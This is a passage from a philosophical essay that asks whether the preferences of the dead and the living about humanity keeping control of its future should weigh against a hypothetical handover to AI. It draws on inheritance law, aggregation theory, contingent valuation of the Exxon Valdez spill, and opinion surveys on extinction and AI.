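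Guessing what the dead would want is also unreliable. Smolensky cites a study of terminally ill patients whose relatives or other surrogates correctly predicted their treatment wishes only 66% of the time. *'Digital resurrection' leaves legal, moral questions to the living* (O'Grady, 2026) describes how the family of Christopher Pelkey, who was shot dead in Arizona in 2021, made an AI video of him for the gunman's sentencing. His sister didn't know whether he would have forgiven the gunman, so she didn't have the avatar do so. The judge imposed a longer sentence than the prosecution had requested. In September 2026, an appeals court overturned the sentence, calling the judge's reliance on the video a fundamental error.

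### Why the living obey

Smolensky prefers the interest explanation. She thinks a legal right exists to protect somebody's interest, so people who can't make choices can still have rights, as infants and people in comas do. Some interests can outlast the person, such as an interest in one's reputation or in the survival of one's children. A landowner suffers a legal wrong if someone trespasses on his land, even if he never learns of it, and she sees no reason to treat the dead differently.

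As evidence, Smolensky points out that judges often speak of dead people's rights. Margaret McIntyre died during a lawsuit over a $100 fine for distributing anonymous leaflets, and her husband, as her executor, continued the case to the Supreme Court. Smolensky argues that if only the public's interest in free speech were at stake, we would expect courts to let an organization, rather than the estate, take over such cases. This is suggestive, but judges also speak of corporations' rights, and few people conclude from this that a corporation's life can go badly.

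The interest explanation has most trouble with rights that end at death. In the United States, an executor can't sue someone for libeling the dead, though many people care more about their reputation than about much of what they own. *You can't take it with you* (2010), a review of Madoff's *Immortality and the law*, describes the American view as being that people can control their property after death, but not their body or reputation. *Hecht* shows that this is too simple. Still, if legislators were trying to protect the interests of the dead, it would be odd for them to protect property so much better than the body or reputation.

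Time limits are another difficulty. When Smolensky wrote in 2009, most states that limited how long publicity rights last after death set the limit somewhere from 40 to 100 years. She argues that a dead person's interests can't grow, because he can't reorder his preferences, and that they shrink as memories of him fade. But an interest that can't grow could stay the same, as the wheat breeder's would on the preference view. The limits make more sense as a compromise between heirs who want the income and other people who want to use the material.

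The security explanation accounts well for strong property rights, but not for rights given to people who are already dead. In 2007, California passed a law to let the estates of long-dead stars claim publicity rights. Marilyn Monroe died in 1962, so the law could not have encouraged her to do anything. Her estate's lawyer said it would help people respect her wishes. The security explanation also implies that there is nothing wrong with breaking a deathbed promise if nobody will ever find out, since a secret betrayal makes no one else less secure. Most people would still think the promise is binding.

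The comfort explanation fits the family's veto over organ donation and the rules that give relatives access to a dead person's medical records. The legal scholar Williams (2018) uses it to defend someone who believes that death is oblivion but is still distressed when her brother's enemies decapitate his corpse. Evolution and research on bereavement can explain her distress, so she needn't believe that anyone has harmed him. But comforting survivors can't be why courts enforce wills that disinherit children or make them give up a fiancée to inherit, because the survivors are the ones who complain about these wills.

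A mixture of the three explanations fits the law better than any one of them, so the law is poor evidence about welfare. *Privacy law and the dead* (2026) uses the same kind of argument as the case of the betrayed friend to defend privacy rights after death, but a judge can enforce a will without accepting that argument. Legal practice supports Sobel's weaker claim that people's wishes can deserve weight.

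### The earth belongs to the living

Thomas Jefferson thought the living had no duty to obey the wishes of the dead. In a letter to James Madison in 1789, he called it self-evident that the earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living, meaning that they may use it but must not ruin it for those who come next. He calculated from mortality tables that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. A new majority would then be living under laws it had never chosen, so he concluded that every constitution, law and public debt should expire after that time.

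Jefferson did not object to inheritance, but he thought that a man's children inherit his land because a law made by the living gives it to them, not because he has a natural right to dispose of it. He still held this view in 1824, when he wrote in a letter that Smolensky quotes, "The Creator has made the earth for the living, not the dead."

Madison replied that the living also inherit improvements, such as cleared land and the benefits of a war for independence, and may owe something in return. He also thought that leaving a law in place can count as consenting to it. His first point, which resembles Kaczmarek and Beard's argument about past sacrifices, may justify repaying a debt that paid for the improvements, but it doesn't show that we should do whatever the dead wanted.

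Jefferson's principle also restricts the living, because they will be the dead of later generations. If people alive today irreversibly handed control to AI systems, they would bind anyone born later more tightly than a perpetual trust could. On Jefferson's view, those later people would have a complaint, but the retired nurse would not.

### From a bequest to a wish about humanity

The nurse's wish is more like a vote than a bequest. Smolensky imagines a man whose will tells his executor to vote Republican for him in every future election. He might appoint a like-minded proxy and leave detailed instructions, so his vote could adapt to new circumstances. She thinks the main objection is that he wouldn't have to live with the results, which might distort his preferences at the expense of people who would. The same objection applies to counting the nurse's wish when later generations decide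 who should govern them.

Courts defer to Buck partly because the money was hers. Nobody owns humanity's future, so the nurse can't claim the authority over it that Buck had over her oil stock. The nurse's wish is also much less definite. A judge can check whether trustees are spending money in Marin, but it is harder to say whether humanity still runs its own affairs if elected officials follow an AI system's advice on everything.

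The practice of interpreting wishes by their purpose is easier to apply here. If later people had good reasons to hand some decisions to AI systems, they could still ask what people like the nurse had cared about, and perhaps keep the power to take those decisions back. This would be a kind of cy-près, and it would burden them much less than following her wishes exactly. Smolensky finds that courts are most willing to honor the wishes of the dead when the living lose little by it.

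The nurse could also act on her wish by leaving her savings to a charity that teaches people about self-government. A court could make the trustees spend the money on such teaching for centuries, but it could not make people continue to govern themselves.

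## Whether many weak preferences can outweigh a few strong ones

Courts honor the wishes of the dead most readily when doing so does little harm to the living, but keeping people in charge of civilization might harm them a great deal. Suppose governments ban a type of AI system that could lead to the handover but would also have found cures for several fatal diseases. The ban gives billions of people a better chance of getting a future they want but won't live to see, while a much smaller number die early from those diseases. An individualist who adds up preferences has to say how many wishes about the future balance one early death.

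### The break-even weight

Suppose 4.8 billion of the 8 billion people now alive want humanity to keep directing its future. They all want this equally strongly, and would still want it if they knew they would die without learning the outcome. The other 3.2 billion don't mind either way. The ban lowers the probability of the handover by 10 percentage points, say from 50% to 40%. But it also causes 12.5 million of the people who don't mind to each die 40 years early, a total loss of 500 million life-years.

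Let w be the weight of one supporter's wish, measured in years of life. If w is 2, then human control of the future is worth as much to her as two more years of life. The ban does more good than harm if:

4.8 billion × 0.10 × w > 500 million

The two sides are equal when w is 500 million ÷ 480 million, or about 1.04 years. If the ban prevented a handover that would otherwise be certain, we would multiply by 1 instead of 0.10, and each wish would need to be worth only 0.104 years, or about 38 days.

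Those 38 days are each supporter's share of the loss, 500 million life-years divided among 4.8 billion people. If the ban guarantees what a supporter wants, her wish only has to be worth 38 days to her. If it improves the odds by 10 percentage points, she gets on average a tenth of the wish's value, so the wish has to be worth ten times as much.

Asking people what they would give up may not measure w. If the retired nurse says she would trade a year of her life to keep people in charge, her answer, like the choice of the rain forest in Sobel's example, may reflect how much she would sacrifice rather than how much she stands to gain.

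### Who belongs in the sum

Now suppose we also count the dead, and that 50 billion of them, roughly half of everyone who has died, had the same wish. There are then 54.8 billion supporters. The ban and its costs are unchanged, but the break-even weight of each wish falls from 1.04 years to 0.091 years, or about 33 days.

The table shows some other ways of counting, assuming that 2 billion of the people who don't mind are children too young to have a view.

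| Whose wishes count | Supporters minus opponents | Break-even weight |
|---|---|---|
| Living people who have the wish | 4.8 billion | 1.04 years |
| Also the children, if they will all come to share it | 6.8 billion | About 9 months |
| Everyone alive, if all would share it on reflection | 8 billion | About 7.5 months |
| Living people who have the wish, and 50 billion of the dead | 54.8 billion | 33 days |
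| Living people who have the wish, minus 4 billion later people who prefer AI direction | 0.8 billion | 6.25 years |

A survey of adults would give us only the figure in the top row. If the people it leaves out also have preferences that count, it undercounts what is at stake. But to reach 50 billion supporters by adding them, we have to attribute a wish to people based on what they might have said. Most of the dead never imagined an AI system, and a great many died as small children. A farmer who died in 1400 may have wanted his descendants to prosper without having any view about who should direct civilization.

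The same is true of living people who have never thought about the question. Leaving them out assumes they are indifferent, while including them counts a preference they would form as one they already have.

Counting people born later raises a different problem. If 10 billion of them would prefer AI direction as strongly as the 4.8 billion oppose it, the total counts against the ban even if the ban has no other drawback. An individualist can exclude most of these later people by counting only those who exist in both outcomes. But if she also counts the dead, she includes people who will never live with the result while excluding nearly everyone who will.

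### The transmitter room

Many philosophers would object to the ban no matter how many people supported it. T. M. Scanlon gives the standard example in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting a World Cup broadcast for 15 minutes, and the match has another hour to run. Scanlon thinks they should free him at once, however many people are watching.

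If a billion people are watching, they will lose about 28,500 years of viewing time in total. Anyone who simply adds up losses may have to leave Jones where he is until the match ends.

One response is never to add up different people's losses, but that seems too strict. As Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, observes, many people think we should save a large number from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death. Many of them also think we should save one person from death rather than any number from a very minor harm. He proposes a principle that fits both judgments, which Tomlin sets out step by step in *On Limited Aggregation*:

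1. Everyone whose welfare is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Claims compete if we can't satisfy them all.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain and the worse off she would otherwise be.
4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side.
5. We should satisfy the greatest total of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

This is a form of limited aggregation, also called the Relevance View, which Mann (2026) describes as a middle ground between adding everything and adding nothing.

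At the break-even weight, the better chance that the ban gives each supporter is worth 38 days of life. Whether that is enough to be relevant depends on how the 500 million life-years lost to the ban are distributed. The table shows this loss divided among different numbers of people.

| People who bear the cost | Loss to each | Supporter's 38 days as a share of that loss |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5 million | 40 years | 1/384 |
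| 500 million | 1 year | About 1/10 |
| 3.2 billion | 57 days | 2/3 |

Simple addition gives the same result in every row. On Voorhoeve's principle, the supporters' claims would almost certainly be irrelevant if the ban took 40 years of life from each of 12.5 million people, and relevant if it took 57 days from each of 3.2 billion. The principle sets no exact threshold for how strong a claim has to be, so the middle row is hard to judge. Someone might argue that we shouldn't discount a wish for the possibility that the ban may make no difference to it. Even without that discount, each wish is worth 1.04 years, about 1/38 of the loss to a person who dies 40 years early.

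Under limited aggregation, if each supporter's claim is too weak to be relevant, adding 50 billion equally weak claims from the dead makes no difference. Disputes about whom to count therefore matter only if each person's claim is strong enough to be relevant.

Voorhoeve's later article *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* suggests a test for relevance. We should count a person's claim only if we could sympathize with her desire to put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. Most of us can sympathize with someone who wants to save her legs even if a stranger dies as a result. It is harder to sympathize with the nurse if she wants a 30-year-old to die so that her own wish is more likely to come true. If she replies, as she probably would, that she isn't asking for her own sake, then she is no longer pressing a claim based on her own welfare, which is the only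 kind the principle covers.

### A puzzle about combining choices

Joe Horton argues that limited aggregation faces a fatal dilemma. Some versions let a losing group overtake a winning one even though the winning group gains more and stronger new supporters than the losing group does. Other versions can turn two losing groups into winners when the groups are combined.

For example, a combination might do this by treating a claim as relevant if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest competing claim.

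- In one choice, we can save Ann from losing 41 years of life or Bob from losing 40. We should save Ann.
- In another, we can save 1,000 people from losing one year each or ten people from losing ten years each. One year is a tenth of ten, so the smaller claims are relevant, and we should save the thousand.
- Now suppose we must save either Ann and the thousand or Bob and the ten. The one-year claims now compete with Bob's 40 years, so they are irrelevant. That leaves 41 years on Ann's side against 140 on Bob's, and we should save Bob and the ten.

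A government that considered the choices separately would therefore save Ann and the thousand, while one that combined the choices in a single bill would let all these people die sooner. Hart (not the H. L. A. Hart who answered Dworkin) argues in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* that Horton's problem is neither fatal nor a dilemma. A limited aggregationist can say that a claim's relevance is bound to change when the competing claims do. This reply is consistent, but awkward for a policy like the ban, which legislators could easily package with something else.

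Hart points out that the alternative, simple addition, can let enough fleeting itches outweigh a serious harm. Alec Walen has proposed a compromise that avoids a sharp cutoff, in which a claim's weight declines gradually to zero as the gap between it and the strongest competing claim widens.

### Contractualist limits

Scanlon's own theory, contractualism, is stricter than Voorhoeve's. Under it, an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it, and they may object only to what the principle would mean for an individual. We compare complaints one at a time, so it makes no difference whether the ban has 4.8 billion supporters or one. The strongest complaint against the ban comes from someone who will die 40 years early, and no single supporter has a complaint that strong.

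Finneron-Burns applies contractualism to extinction in *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2020). She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong. It would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilization, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatize people psychologically. She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two reasons.

The handover case involves no early deaths, so her argument gives us very little reason to object to it. If the prospect of humanity being directed by AI drove some people to despair, her argument would give weight to their despair but not to the end of human self-government itself.

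An individualist can object that the nurse's frustrated preference, unlike the loss of civilization, belongs to a particular person. Scanlon's "Preference and Urgency" (1975) answers this with the case of a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. It doesn't follow that his claim to our help with the monument is as strong as his claim to our help in getting food. Similarly, even if the nurse would give up a year of her life to keep people in charge, her claim on others need not be as strong as a sick man's claim to another year of life. If Scanlon is right, the break-even calculation is wrong to measure the strength of people's claims by what they would give up.

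In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) challenge Finneron-Burns's and Frick's assumption that merely possible people have no claims on us. If they do have claims, there could be an enormous number of complaints against extinction. This wouldn't help the ban's supporters much, because a handover need not prevent anyone from living a good life.

### Norcross's defense of addition

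Alastair Norcross defends adding up benefits and harms across people in "Comparing Harms" (1997), with the speed limit as one of his examples. Lowering it to 50 miles per hour would save many lives a year, but most people think the convenience of driving faster justifies a higher limit. Each driver saves only a little time per trip, so it seems that many small benefits can outweigh some deaths.

Critics can reply that drivers accept a small risk in return for a benefit to themselves. If the example is changed so that everyone alive faces the same risk from the ban, each person has a 1 in 640 chance of losing 40 years, which is equivalent to losing 23 days for certain. At the break-even weight, supporters gain 38 days and lose 23, a net gain of 15 days. The other 3.2 billion people only lose 23 days. The comparison with speed limits therefore gives supporters a reason to accept the risk for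 themselves, but not to impose it on people who get nothing in return. Norcross could answer that traffic also kills pedestrians who never drive.

His other argument uses a chain of comparisons. Suppose 12.5 million people each lose 40 years. It seems at least as bad if 25 million people each lose 20 years, and at least as bad again if 50 million each lose 10. After eight steps of doubling the number of people and halving the loss, 3.2 billion people each lose 57 days. If each outcome is at least as bad as the one before it, the last must be at least as bad as the first, so many small losses can together be as bad as millions of early deaths.

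A limited aggregationist can accept every step and still deny that we should prefer 12.5 million early deaths to 3.2 billion small losses, because a loss of 57 days may be relevant to a loss of 114 days but not to a loss of 40 years. Her choices then no longer form a consistent ranking from best to worst. This is a serious problem, but many people would rather accept it than leave Jones under the transmitter.

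### Measuring how much people care

Even if we may add up people's preferences, we need to know how strong each one is. Economists usually measure existence value by contingent valuation, a survey method that asks people what they would pay for a public good under a specific plan.

The best-known example followed the March 1989 spill of 11 million gallons of oil from the tanker Exxon Valdez into Alaska's Prince William Sound. The state of Alaska funded a survey to find out what the damage was worth to Americans in general, most of whom would never go there. According to *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003), the researchers spent 18 months developing the questionnaire, with six focus groups and four pilot surveys. Interviewers then questioned 1,043 people from a national sample in person for about 40 minutes each, with a response rate of 75.2%.

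Respondents heard about a plan to prevent another such spill for ten years by having two Coast Guard ships escort every tanker through the Sound. The researchers randomly assigned each household a one-time tax amount and asked whether the respondent would vote for the plan at that price.

| Tax per household | Voted for | Voted against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 67% | 30% | 3% |
| $30 | 52% | 39% | 9% |
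| $60 | 51% | 44% | 6% |
| $120 | 34% | 59% | 7% |

Carson and colleagues then asked respondents who had said yes about a higher price and the others about a lower one. From both answers, they estimated that the median household would pay about $30. Their estimate of the mean was $97 under one statistical model and $79 under another, which allowed for people who would pay nothing. Multiplying the median by the number of English-speaking households gives $2.8 billion, and using the $79 mean instead gives $7.19 billion.

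The median shows what price would win a referendum, but adding up preferences requires the mean, which is more sensitive to a few people who care a great deal. Fewer than 9% of respondents seemed willing to pay over $250, and we can't tell from their answers how much more they would pay.

If officials value a year of life at $100,000, each of the ban's 4.8 billion supporters would have to be willing to pay about $10,400 for it to break even. At $97 each, their payments would cover less than 1% of the cost. However, people may care far more about humanity's future than about an Alaskan bay, and many supporters couldn't afford to pay $10,400.

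A more basic worry is that people's answers may not depend on the size of the good they are asked to value. In another study, shoppers in a mall said they would pay about the same to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from oil. Carson replies that the questionnaire also described these numbers as tiny fractions of a very large population, from "much less than 1%" to "about 2%". When Michael Hanemann repeated the study with 1% and 10% of the birds at risk, respondents offered noticeably more to save the larger share. Carson also found 30 tests in which answers did vary with the size of the good, but he concedes that surveys about small probabilities often fail.

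That concession matters for the ban. Suppose people would each pay $100 to make the handover 10 percentage points less likely, and the same $100 to make it one point less likely. Preventing the handover for certain is then worth $1,000 to each of them if we scale up from the larger reduction, but $10,000 if we scale up from the smaller one.

Diamond and Hausman (1994) conclude that contingent valuation surveys aren't suitable for assessing damages or for cost-benefit analysis. They think a credible survey should pass an adding-up test. What people would pay for one lake, plus what they would pay for a second lake once they have paid for the first, should equal what they would pay for both together. They knew of no survey that had passed. They attribute this to people having no real preferences for the surveys to measure, rather than to poor survey design. If people also have no real preferences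 about humanity's future, most of the preferences we are adding up don't exist.

Carson answers that people fail the same test with goods they know well. In one experiment, students' valuations of coffee and pizza didn't add up, but nobody concludes from this that students have no preferences about pizza. He also reports that survey estimates of value average 0.89 times the estimates researchers infer from behavior, such as how far people travel to a fishing site.

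Both sides had a stake in the outcome. Carson led the economic work on the government's damage assessment, and Exxon sponsored much of the early criticism. An expert panel chaired by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow cautiously supported using well-conducted surveys as a starting point for courts. Whitehead (2013) accused Hausman of reviewing the later evidence selectively, but agreed the debate was still open.

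The reply about pizza is good, but the evidence from fishing trips doesn't apply to the handover, because people's travel can't show how much they care about events after their deaths. Carson also thinks surveys work best when respondents believe the government will use their answers and can make them pay. Few people would believe that about a survey on who should direct civilization in a hundred years.

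### Comparing convictions between people

Even if we had reliable answers from everyone, we would still have to compare one person's wish with another's, and this is especially hard when a wish expresses a moral belief.

We can at least roughly compare two people's pain, perhaps by how completely it takes over their attention. But a moral conviction may involve no particular feeling. Someone can believe that human self-government matters more than anything else and rarely think about it.

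Asking how much of their lives people would give up doesn't provide a common unit for measuring the strength of their preferences. A monk who expects little from his remaining years might give up ten to keep people in charge. A mother of three might refuse to give up more than a month because her children need her. The monk's larger number may show only that he values a year of life less.

Answers to such questions also vary enormously. In a 2019 survey, the research organization IDinsight asked people in Ghana and Kenya to choose between saving a child's life and giving cash to the community. Thirty-eight percent still chose the child when the cash reached the maximum of $10 million. Of those who switched to the cash, 54% did so below $30,000. Some respondents said that money and lives can't be compared. If someone says the same about human control of the future, no finite sum of money could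 match her preference, and accepting her answer as stated would let it outweigh everyone else's.

We could prevent this by giving everyone the same 100 points to divide among the things they care about. Suppose Ana gives 90 points to humanity's future and 10 to her garden. Ben cares about humanity's future as much as Ana does, but he cares ten times as much about animal suffering as about humanity, so he gives humanity 9 points and animals 91. Ana's wish about humanity now counts ten times as much as Ben's only because Ben also cares so much about animals. We might defend this as a fair way to share influence, as we defend giving everyone one vote, but the points don't measure how much each person stands to lose.

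### When the sum would be decisive

To decide on the ban, we would need to know how many people have a wish that still applies after their deaths, whose wishes to include, how much each wish weighs on a common scale, and how much the ban changes the odds. We would also have to decide whether many small claims can together outweigh a few large ones, and we can't answer that with a survey.

Changing two of these inputs shows how uncertain the required value of each wish is. If there are only 2 billion supporters and the ban makes the handover one percentage point less likely, each wish has to be worth 25 years of life. If we include the 50 billion dead and the ban is certain to work, 3.3 days is enough. Hardly anyone could confidently say that the value of the nurse's wish falls outside that range.

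Adding up preferences is more useful when a policy does little harm. If the ban led to the loss of one million life-years instead of 500 million, each of the original 4.8 billion supporters would need a wish worth only about 18 hours of life. And if the ban imposed only a small tax on everyone, with no early deaths, no opponent would have a claim strong enough to make the supporters' claims irrelevant.

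## How much people care about humanity's future and human control of AI

The calculation about the ban assumed that 60% of people alive today want humanity to keep directing its future. That figure was made up. Pollsters have asked many related questions about extinction, future generations and AI, and the answers depend heavily on how they ask.

### Whether people think extinction is uniquely bad

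*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) reports a series of studies with 2,507 participants in total. The researchers first asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said yes. Respondents also felt strongly that humanity should prevent it, with an average answer of 6.0 on a scale from 1 to 7.

Someone could give these answers just because extinction would kill billions. To test whether people also mind losing humanity's future, Schubert and colleagues adapted a thought experiment of Parfit's with three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most participants ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked these participants which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and everyone dying. People who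 mainly mind the deaths should choose the first difference, which involves four times as many deaths, while those who mainly mind losing the future should choose the second, because humanity could recover if 20% of people survived.

Parfit expected most people to choose the first difference, although he thought the second was greater. Most did, but the result changed when the researchers varied the story. One version was about zebras instead of people. In another, the catastrophe left people unable to have children but killed nobody. A third reminded participants that humanity could have a long future if it survived, and a fourth described that future as free of war, crime and depression. The table shows how many people chose the second difference, meaning they thought extinction was uniquely bad.

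| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not tested |
| Sterility instead of death | 47% | 29% | Not tested |
| Reminder about the long-term future | 50% | 39% | Not tested |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

These percentages leave out participants who ranked the three outcomes in some other order, who made up between 8% and 34% of each group.

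The sterility version is the closest to the handover case, because nobody dies early in it. It doubled the British figure, but the American increase was not statistically significant. Sterility is also a serious personal loss for people who want children, and most of that loss has already happened once 80% of people are sterile. Participants who chose the first difference may have been thinking of those people.

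The study doesn't show how many people share the retired nurse's wish. The low figures in the first row don't show that people are indifferent, because she could badly want humanity to continue and still think that more than six billion deaths would be the greater loss. On the other hand, many of the people who chose the second difference in the utopian version may have been thinking of how happy future people would be, and the welfare aggregation view can explain that without assuming that anyone cares about humanity as such.

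The effect of the reminder makes it unclear which figures the accounting formula should use. A short text can double the number of people who think extinction is uniquely bad, either because it reminds them of a long-term future they already care about or because it makes them start to care. Schubert and colleagues favor the first explanation, and think people sympathize so strongly with the victims that they neglect what happens later. They also found that participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to judge extinction uniquely bad. An individualist who counts the preferences people would have on reflection can therefore use the higher figures, but James, who counted only the claims people actually make, would have to use the lower ones.

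*Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. Participants thought society should spend much more on preventing extinction, but they didn't place it above every other issue.

### Caring about future generations and paying for them

*How Much Do We Value Future Generations?* (Fairbrother, Arrhenius and colleagues, 2020) reports a 2019 survey of 4,723 adults in Sweden, Spain, South Korea and China. It tested whether people care about later generations, since slow progress on climate change may suggest that they don't. Respondents rated how much they cared about the quality of life of people not yet born, from 0 to 10. The share who answered 5 or higher was 95% in China, 83% in Spain, 74% in Sweden and 54% in South Korea. In all four countries, most people also answered at least 5 when asked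 how willing they were to lower their own standard of living so that future people could live better.

A score of 5 is only the midpoint, and respondents give up nothing by answering generously. The Chinese sample included nobody over 50 and the South Korean sample nobody over 54. This probably raised the averages a little, because older respondents expressed less concern in every country.

Each respondent then considered a policy to reduce either global warming or the national debt. The researchers presented both as sacrifices by people today for the benefit of people in the future. Support was moderate, and it fell by about 1.1 points out of 10 in Spain and 0.25 in China when the policy involved higher taxes.

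Unwillingness to pay for the policies does not necessarily show a lack of concern for future people. Fairbrother and colleagues found that trust in institutions, such as parliament and universities, predicted support for the policies about as well as concern for future people did. Many respondents also doubted that the policies would help anyone. For example, a woman may care a great deal about people born in 2100 but oppose a carbon tax because she expects the government to waste the money.

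Distrust can't be the whole explanation, since people may also doubt a policy because they don't want to pay for it. The survey provides some evidence of this. Respondents who had just answered a question about taxes were less confident in government policies generally, including those that had nothing to do with taxes. So distrust accounts for some of the opposition, but we can't say how much.

Law, Young and Syropoulos, in *Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations*, asked roughly 500 Americans how much moral concern they had for people alive today and for each of the next 50 generations, counting 25 years as a generation. On average, concern fell to zero at the 28th generation. Another 500 Americans guessed this average, and their guesses averaged 21. Americans also thought elected officials should consider about 16 generations when making laws, but guessed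 that other Americans would say 13. Politicians who rely on their impressions of what voters want would probably underestimate voters' concern for future generations.

The average of 28 may not describe many people, however. The standard deviation was 21 generations on a scale that stopped at 50, so many people must have stopped caring after a few generations while many others cared about nearly all of them. The question also doesn't measure whether people want there to be a 40th generation. Someone can believe that the interests of that generation will matter if it exists without caring whether it ever exists.

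People's feelings seem to weaken with distance in time. *Intertemporal Empathy Decline* (Coleman and DeSteno, 2024) reports four experiments in which 4,698 participants felt less empathy for someone who would suffer in the future than for someone suffering now. People's preferences about the future may therefore be weaker too. But a man can feel very little when he thinks about his baby granddaughter's old age and still strongly want it to be comfortable.

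### What people do with their money

Some people think behavior is better evidence than surveys. If we cared deeply about distant generations, they argue, we would save for them, and hardly anyone does. People mostly spend their savings on themselves or leave them to their children. In much of the world, people are having fewer children than ever, and they keep burning cheap fossil fuels despite decades of warnings. Those who make this argument can accept that people would like humanity to continue, but say the wish is weak compared with people's interest in their own lives. If so, living people might gain more from the medicines AI could provide than they would lose by handing it control.

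The obvious reply is that people don't expect their savings to affect humanity's survival. Suppose a woman would give up $1 million to guarantee that humanity survives. She could put aside $1,000 for posterity, but she thinks this would raise the chance of survival by only one in a billion. That improvement is worth a tenth of a cent to her, so she spends the money on something else. Saving it would make sense only if she valued humanity's survival at more than $1 trillion. We can therefore learn almost nothing about how much she cares from her failure to save.

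This reply also works for birth rates, since no couple decides by itself whether humanity continues. It works less well for climate policy. A national carbon tax makes everyone pay and has a much larger effect than one person's savings, so opposing it is better evidence of weak concern. But Fairbrother and colleagues found that some opponents don't believe the policy will work.

Future people may be richer than we are, which is another possible reason for not saving, but most people don't seem to think this way. Fairbrother and colleagues found that people who expected later generations to be better off were more willing to make sacrifices for them.

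The reply about savings doesn't show that the preferences are strong either. People vote in national elections and donate to save whales, though one vote or donation rarely makes a visible difference. If billions of people strongly wanted humanity to survive, we might expect more of them to give money to that cause too. Schubert and colleagues note that society devotes relatively little to reducing the risk of extinction. Perhaps few people know of any organization that could use their money well, in which case the lack of donations is no better evidence about their preferences than the lack of savings.

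The economist Robin Hanson ran online polls, described in *Who Cares About The Future?*, that asked how much weight people put, in all their choices, on what will happen after they die. The median answer was 3.3%. When he asked only about effects on their children, grandchildren, nieces and nephews, the median was 9.4%, and for effects on everyone else it was 1.2%. The two parts add up to over three times the whole, so people don't have a stable figure in mind. Hanson thinks answers about the broader category tend to be more accurate, and concludes that people care very little about what happens after their deaths except to their young relatives.

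Hanson polled his online followers, and the question about everyone else received only 232 responses. His question also has the same problem as the argument from saving. The nurse would have to give a number close to zero because hardly any of her choices affect humanity's future, even though she cares about that future more than about most things in her own life.

### Worry about AI and the wish for control

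Americans have become more worried about AI. In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, and 9% were more excited than concerned (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). In another Pew survey, of 5,119 adults in February 2026, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Forty percent expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, while 16% expected a positive one.

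Many of these people are probably not thinking about humanity's long-term future. In the June survey, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. In the February survey, 71% thought AI would make their personal information less secure.

In June 2025, Pew surveyed 5,023 adults and found that 61% wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives, up from 55% in 2024 (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025, *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*). A wish to control the AI in one's own life no longer applies after one's death, so the handover can't frustrate it. An individualist therefore can't use this result to show that most Americans would lose something by a handover. *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), a commentary from the American think tank FAI, similarly describes a wish to control one's own life.

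None of these polls asked respondents to imagine that they would be dead and never learn the outcome. Questions about the next 20 years or about daily life encourage most people to think about a future they expect to see, so we can't tell how many of their worries depend on being alive.

Kennedy and colleagues also asked people to explain their views in their own words. Of the 57% who rated AI's risks to society as high, 27% feared that AI would erode human abilities and relationships, for example by making people lazy or less creative. Another 17% mentioned people's ability to control AI. That is about 10% of all adults, and some of them may only have meant that regulators would be too slow. The question asked only for people's main reason, so others may share this concern.

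The American percentages may not hold for the rest of the world. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that people in many of the 24 other countries where Pew asked about AI are less concerned about it than Americans are.

### Wanting AI to be safe and wanting people to be in charge

Someone may object to AI taking over because she fears it will hurt people, or because she wants people to run their own affairs even if AI systems would do it just as safely. The difference matters because nobody now alive is harmed in the handover case. If later people are just as safe, the handover frustrates only the desire for people to run their own affairs.

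In their 2025 survey, Kennedy and colleagues asked whether AI should play a role in making decisions about how to govern the country. Sixty percent said it should have no role, and 27% were willing to give it one. Many of those who said no may have been imagining a chatbot making stupid mistakes. But 66% also wanted AI to have no role in judging whether two people could fall in love, and 73% wanted it to have none in advising people on their faith in God. Safety probably wasn't the main reason for these answers. Some respondents may just think AI would be bad at these things, but others probably want certain parts of life to be left to humans.

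A survey for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restrictions on advanced AI, asked more directly about AI replacing human decisions. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes the results as a clear mandate for policymakers to be cautious. The consulting firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. Before answering, they read that "superhuman AI" would be able to outmaneuver human organizations, that supporters promise enormous benefits, and that critics warn of extreme risks.

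Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that 65% of respondents thought the replacement of human decision-making was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. Nearly the same share said this about human extinction (66%) and about AI becoming impossible to control (66%). Respondents probably don't consider these three outcomes equally bad, so they may have been expressing a general dislike of superhuman AI each time.

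The survey also didn't ask people to choose between costs and benefits. Sixty-six percent said creating abundance was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, so at least 31% accepted both that reason and the objection about human decision-making, and we don't know which they would put first.

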